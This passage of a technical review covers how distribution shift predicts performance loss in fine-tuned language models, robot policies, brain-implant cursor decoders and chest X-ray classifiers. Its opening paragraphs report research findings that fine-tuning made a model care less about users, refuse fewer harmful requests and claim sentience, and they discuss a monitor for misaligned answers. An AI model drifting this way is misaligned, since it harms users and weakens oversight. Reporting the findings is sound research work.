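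Treating a shared drift as noise would also be a mistake, because behaviour can drift in a shared way too. In their main experiments, on a newer model, Hunter and colleagues found that training on almost any trait tended to make the model care less about the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient. Averaged over the trained traits, the changes closely matched the difference between this model and its base version, from before its developers trained it as an assistant. The correlation was 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning for any purpose seems to undo some of the assistant training. This cannot explain the shared drift in the 24 models, which started from a base version and had no assistant training to undo, so how that drift affected their behaviour remains unclear.

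Nadaf found a similar shared effect at the start of fine-tuning. The first training step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, with cosines of 0.023 and 0.019, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. A monitor based only on this push would have rated the harmless data as more dangerous.

### Representations or undirected distances

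For the last layer of a network, most of the difficulty comes from ignoring direction. If the output layer stays the same and the activations change by a small amount $\Delta h$, the action scores change by $W\Delta h$, where $W$ contains the output weights. The behavioural change is then approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[(W\Delta h)_a\big],$$

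which is half the variance of the score changes across actions, weighted by how often the old policy chose each action. In the car's two-activation layer, moving $h_2$ by 5 raises both scores by 15, so the variance is zero. Moving $h_1$ by only 0.01 raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.002.

The activations therefore contain the information needed to calculate the behavioural change, but a plain distance loses it by weighting every direction equally. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only plain distances on activations, so their $R^2$ of 0.52 to 0.55 is evidence against those distances, not against activations in general.

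But weighting activations in this way only approximates a KL divergence that the engineer could calculate exactly by running both networks. Using activations is worth the extra work if a direction found on some inputs predicts behaviour on others. Nadaf's directions controlled answers to unrelated questions, which is the best evidence that this can work. In the 24 models, however, subtracting the shared drift did not make activation changes match behaviour, which is evidence that it is not easy.

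To get such a measure for the merging car, an engineer could fine-tune several copies on different kinds of traffic and record how each one's driving changed. The engineer would use half of the copies to choose a direction. The other half, trained with a different learning method, would be used to test whether movement along that direction still predicts how the car drives on roads not used in choosing it.

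## Measurements on robots, brain implants and hospital systems

Unplanned changes often affect robots, brain implants and hospital scanners. Distances computed from the incoming data have predicted performance fairly well for a robot that picks up objects and for two people with brain implants. In one hospital system, however, chest X-rays changed detectably during COVID-19 while a classifier's measured performance stayed about the same.

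### Predicting a robot's success rate from edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues, whose method correctly ranked a changed table height as a worse problem for a robot than a person standing nearby, predict success rates in five steps:

1. An image generator edits photographs from the start of familiar episodes to show a new condition, such as blue lighting. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a second model picks the most accurate one or rejects them all. This continues until there are 100 edited photographs for the condition.
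2. The policy turns each edited photograph into an embedding, whose distance from the nearest familiar embeddings serves as its anomaly score.
3. Conformal calibration sets a threshold so that the share of familiar photographs above it matches the policy's failure rate in familiar conditions. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time, so about 35% of familiar photographs lie above the threshold.
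4. The share of edited photographs above the threshold is the anomaly rate.
5. The predicted success rate is one minus the anomaly rate. If 90% of the edited photographs lie above the threshold, the prediction is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a physical robot arm, with at least 20 attempts per policy in each of twelve conditions. The conditions were three colours of lighting, three new table colours, four distracting objects, a different person and a different table height. A success rate measured in 20 attempts is off by up to 0.09 on average, so one policy's average prediction error of 0.10 is about as small as could be measured in these trials. The other policy's average error of 0.19 is about twice what chance would explain, although they describe it as roughly within the noise.

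Changing the table height cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%. Simulating this change took only a crude image edit, which recoloured the table and enlarged the part of the picture that showed it. This moved the objects within the picture, much as a real change in height does.

### Why the anomaly rate need not equal the failure rate

Let $f(s)$ be the chance that the robot fails when the first photograph has anomaly score $s$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. If the scores in some condition have density $p(s)$, then

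$$\text{failure rate}=\int f(s)\,p(s)\,ds,\qquad \text{anomaly rate}=\int_{s>\tau}p(s)\,ds.$$

The choice of $\tau$ makes the two rates equal in familiar conditions. They would stay equal for every other $p(s)$ only if the robot always failed above the threshold and never below it. Suppose instead that objects slip from the gripper at random in 35% of attempts, whatever the photograph looks like. If a new tablecloth pushes 90% of the photographs above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%, but the true rate is still 65%. Equating the two rates is therefore an empirical rule that needs checking for each new robot and task.

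Majumdar and colleagues tested this step separately by replacing the edited photographs with real ones from the trials. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, so even real photographs did not make the predictions accurate. Part of the error is noise, since they had only about 20 real photographs per condition. They also had to adjust the threshold for one policy by hand, because the original threshold flagged most photographs in the new conditions.

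*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tested whether a similar distance, averaged over all the camera images in an episode, separates failed episodes from successful ones. On a two-armed robot, the AUROC (1 means perfect separation) was 0.94 for a task with an Ethernet cable but only 0.66 for one with a pen lid. In the pen task, the robot typically failed by letting the lid slip after grasping it correctly, which is hard to see in an image. The distance also tends to grow during an episode, so if failed attempts last longer, part of the separation may come from their length.

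The choice of layer mattered. Averaged over these two tasks and two simulated benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.82 with features from the policy's image encoder and 0.57 with features taken after its language model. On one benchmark, the later features gave an AUROC of 0.31, so episodes that looked more familiar were more likely to fail. A description of a distance that uses the policy's own embedding therefore needs to name the layer.

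Mahalanobis distance on the image features averaged 0.71, well below the nearest-neighbour distance. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined Mahalanobis distance with a second detector and found that the two caught different kinds of failure.

Calibration data from physical robots can also be scarce. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* set the alarm threshold for its physical task from ten familiar runs. Another familiar run has a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%) of scoring higher than all ten, so no threshold within the range of those ten scores can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

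### Choosing which data to collect

Majumdar and colleagues also used their predictions to improve one of the policies. They collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they predicted the worst performance, which were blue lighting, a blue table and the changed table height. Fine-tuning the policy on a mix of these and the old data multiplied its success rate in those conditions by two to seven. It also multiplied the success rate by two to five under other colours of lighting and table, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. One policy change can thus deal with several shifts, so adding up the sizes of the shifts would overstate the adaptation required.

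The experiment did not test a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from other conditions, so it shows that the new data helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the conditions with the worst predictions.

In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) measured how a policy's performance changed with the number of demonstrations for each factor, such as table height or camera position. They removed a factor's demonstrations from the training data and put them back in stages, training and testing a new policy each time. They then fitted a curve to the results, extended it to predict the benefit of further demonstrations, and allocated the data-collection budget to the factors with the largest predicted gains.

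In five simulated tasks, using the curves to allocate 100 extra demonstrations gave an average success rate of 66.9%. Collecting all 100 for the factor where the policy did worst gave 58.5%, and dividing them equally among the factors gave 55.4%. The factor with the largest performance loss is therefore not always the best one to work on, because extra data may do little to reduce that loss. On physical robots, the curves raised success by up to 26% over existing strategies. Curves based on embedding similarity, which needed no physical tests, worked almost as well.

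These curves come closer to measuring the required adaptation than a distance does, because they show how performance changes with training. But they measure training by the number of demonstrations, and a policy may need many demonstrations to learn a small change in behaviour.

### Simulating the robot's camera with a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tests policies in generated video instead of measuring a distance. The team edited the first camera image to show a new condition, and a video model then generated what the cameras would see as the policy moved the robot's arms. For one policy, the videos predicted that distracting toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Physical trials confirmed this order. Predicted and measured success had a correlation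 of 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions, and the predicted rates were too low.

The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana. An anomaly score might have flagged the brush, but it would not have shown that the robot was reaching for the wrong object.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and measured success rates across six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. Its video model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions. If those actions came from the physical sessions, as seems likely, the method can't replace those sessions. The correlation is also calculated across policies, so it provides little evidence about how one policy responds to different shifts.

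Some physical trials are still necessary because only they can reveal a consistent error, such as the Gemini team's low predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few physical trials with many simulated ones to calculate valid confidence intervals for the real success rate.

### Two people with brain implants

Some people with paralysis can move a computer cursor using electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. A decoder turns the recorded activity into cursor movements, so it corresponds to the policy. Over weeks, control gets worse because the electrodes shift slightly and neurons change what they respond to. The usual remedy is to interrupt the user for a calibration session, in which they move the cursor towards known targets.

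*Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the recordings alone can show when a decoder needs recalibrating. Two people, T11 and T5, used fixed decoders for 142 and 28 days respectively. The error was the angle between the cursor's decoded direction and the direction to the target, which would average 90 degrees if the cursor moved at random. T11's error averaged 27 degrees in the first three months and 88 degrees after that. T5's rose from 40 degrees in the first three sessions to 59 in the last three.

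They described each 20-millisecond moment by nine numbers. Five summarised the neural activity, and four were the decoder's horizontal and vertical output at that moment and the one before. They fitted a Gaussian to the numbers from each minute of use, and a reference Gaussian to the numbers from moments of accurate control in the first session or two. They measured shift as the KL divergence between each minute's Gaussian and the reference.

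Its correlation with the median error in the same minute was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5. Without the decoder's output, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.59.

These figures rest on fewer independent measurements than the total count, because each one-minute window started one second after the previous one and shared 59 seconds of data with it. If each session counted as one observation and the correlations stayed the same, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.80 to 0.98 for T11 (15 sessions) and about −0.2 to 0.97 for T5 (six sessions).

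In T5's last session, on day 28, control partly recovered and the recordings were again closer to those of the early sessions. A measure that only grew with time would not have shown this recovery.

### Why the recordings revealed a changed link

The decoder depends on the link between neural activity and the direction the person intends. This link can change while the distribution of the activity stays the same, just as a mirrored camera can hide a change in the agent's starting side.

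Suppose each neuron's activity is $\cos(\theta-a)$, where $\theta$ is the intended direction and $a$ is the direction that excites the neuron most. If the person moves in all directions equally often, the covariance between two neurons with preferred directions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\tfrac12\cos(a-b).$$

If every preferred direction turned by 90 degrees, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would every covariance. The same patterns of activity would occur as often as before. The KL divergence would therefore be zero, even though the cursor would move at right angles to the direction the person intended. Adding the decoder's output to the comparison would not help, because the output would still point in all directions equally often.

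But if two neurons start with the same preferred direction and only one neuron's direction turns by 90 degrees, their covariance falls from 0.5 to zero. A Gaussian fitted to the recordings would show this change without any information about what the person intended.

The changes in both people were mostly of this second kind. In T11, 125 of 151 direction-sensitive signals changed significantly in both preferred direction and strength in at least one session. In the later sessions, preferred directions had moved by 62 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 34 degrees, so they did not all rotate by the same angle. Pairs of sessions with less similar preferences also had larger KL divergences. The correlation between similarity and divergence was −0.81 for T11 and −0.78 for T5.

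The system also continually corrected for changes in average activity, which probably helped. As a result, the measure largely excluded a common kind of shift that the decoder could already handle. Users could see the cursor, which probably helped too. Pun and colleagues suggest that a person whose cursor drifts may push harder against the drift or pause, which changes the recordings further. Part of the measured shift may therefore be a response to poor control instead of its cause. This possibility weakens the evidence that shift size determines performance loss, but the measure is still just as useful for an alarm.

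An alarm would need a separate threshold for each user. The KL divergence from neural features reached about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so an alarm with a threshold of 1 would never have gone off for T5. Pun and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from earlier sessions with known errors, then adjusting it to the user's feedback. They analysed the recordings afterwards, so they have not yet shown that such an alarm improves control.

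### Recalibrating without an alarm

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no alarm because it updates the decoder after every block of use. The method divides the screen into a grid and infers from the cursor's path which square the person was probably aiming for at each moment. It then retrains the decoder as if these guesses were the true targets, giving more weight to the confident ones.

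A person who sees the cursor going the wrong way steers it back, and the correction helps to reveal the intended target, which is information the recordings lack. If every neuron's preferred direction turned a little, the cursor would follow a curved path but still reach the target, and the decoder could learn from that.

In a month of live use by T5, the method consistently outperformed a fixed decoder and also outperformed a method that transforms new recordings to resemble the old ones. The fixed decoder took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 and 3.6 seconds on day 28. The sessions appear to be the same ones that Pun and colleagues analysed, so the two studies are not independent evidence about how recordings drift.

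As described above, matching distributions cannot correct a common rotation, because it leaves no difference between them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that this symmetry explains many of the method's failures. The method has worked better on recordings from monkeys. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023) tested three versions on seven datasets from six monkeys. With the best version, $R^2$ on the day after training was only 0.02 lower than for a decoder retrained that day, though the gap grew with time.

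Wilson and colleagues also simulated 60 days of steady drift.

| Method | Average time per target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Fixed decoder | 9.6 s |
| Inferred targets, one update at the end | 7.9 s |
| Inferred targets, daily updates | 1.5 s |
| Known targets, daily recalibration | 1.5 s |

The total shift is the same in every row. The method with inferred targets could recover from one day's drift but usually not from 60 days' drift at once, so its capacity to adapt limits how much drift it can correct in each step, not the total across steps. Aligning distributions daily took about twice as long per target as recalibrating with known targets. Each alignment added a small error that the method could not later remove.

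Continual updates still depend on the user being able to reach most targets. In five years of recordings from T5, decoder weights from sessions one or two weeks apart differed by a median angle of 71 degrees, compared with 41 degrees within a session. Every method without known targets failed when the angle approached 90 degrees. A person who returns to the implant after a month away might therefore start with an angle too large for continual updates to correct. A KL alarm could then prompt a calibration session with known targets.

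### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found a clear shift in chest X-rays that hardly changed a classifier's average AUROC. They analysed 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital system with three sites. Using samples of 500 images, they ran an MMD test on image embeddings combined with the classifier's outputs for 14 findings. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay.

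The stable average does not prove that the shift was harmless. The labels did not include COVID-19. A program had extracted them from radiologists' reports, so they may have drifted too. Averaging can also hide changes in the scores for individual findings. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings changed more.

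AUROC also measures only how well a classifier ranks patients, so it can stay constant while a tool becomes much less useful. *A Prospective Observational Study* followed a live tool for detecting COVID-19 at twelve US hospitals. In the pilot week of November 2020, 20.4% of the X-rays it assessed came from patients with the disease, compared with 4.8% between January and mid-March 2021. If such a tool flagged 70% of patients with COVID-19 and 20% of the others in both periods, its AUROC could stay the same, but the share of flagged patients who have the disease would fall from 47% to 15%. If only the prevalence has changed, subtracting a single number, about 1.6, from the log-odds of every prediction is enough to restore correct probabilities.

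The combined test in Kore and colleagues' study was also more sensitive to some shifts than to others. With 4,000 images on each side of the comparison, it detected a shift when they replaced 5% of a sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. This may be partly because replacing 5% nearly doubled the share of young patients, while replacing 30% raised the share of older patients only from 62% to about 73%. But the same reasoning doesn't work for inpatients and outpatients, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

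Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, studied the difference between detectable and harmful shift in a controlled experiment on two chest X-ray classifiers. They changed the internal representation only in directions that the output layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to thirteen decimal places. An MMD alarm on the representation still went off in all six tests, while an alarm on the output scores never did. When they altered the images in 30 ordinary ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, the representation alarm went off 97% of the time and the output alarm 52%.

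They then tried to predict the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The change in the average output probabilities predicted it best, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average rise. This is partly expected, because both quantities come from the same probabilities. For a fall in AUROC, the same predictor did worse than guessing the average, while the distance between representations did better, so the best measure of shift depends on which kind of performance loss matters.

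Both classifiers fell below the minimum quality that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. But the same contrast between the alarms appeared with two other networks that passed a similar check.

### Unplanned changes and small samples

Records from physical systems contain changes that a simulation's designer may not think of. In Wilson and colleagues' simulation, neural activity drifted steadily away from its starting point, but T5's actual activity partly returned to it. During the pandemic, the virus changed the X-rays while public health rules kept other patients away. This drop in patients was part of the shift, and it could also delay detection because a sample of 500 images could take longer to collect.

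Causes are harder to separate in natural records because nobody can observe what March 2020 would have been like without COVID-19. Similarly, Pun and colleagues could not tell how much of the change in T11's neural activity came from the neurons themselves and how much came from T11's attempts to compensate.

The records also cover very few cases. Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies on one robot and one grasping task, and Kore and colleagues studied one classifier in one hospital system. Both implant studies drew on the same two people, T5 and T11, and only T5 tried the continual recalibration live. An engineer choosing a starting threshold for a third user needs to know how much the relationship between shift and error varies between people. More recording from T5 and T11 would only make the estimate of that relationship more precise for each of them.
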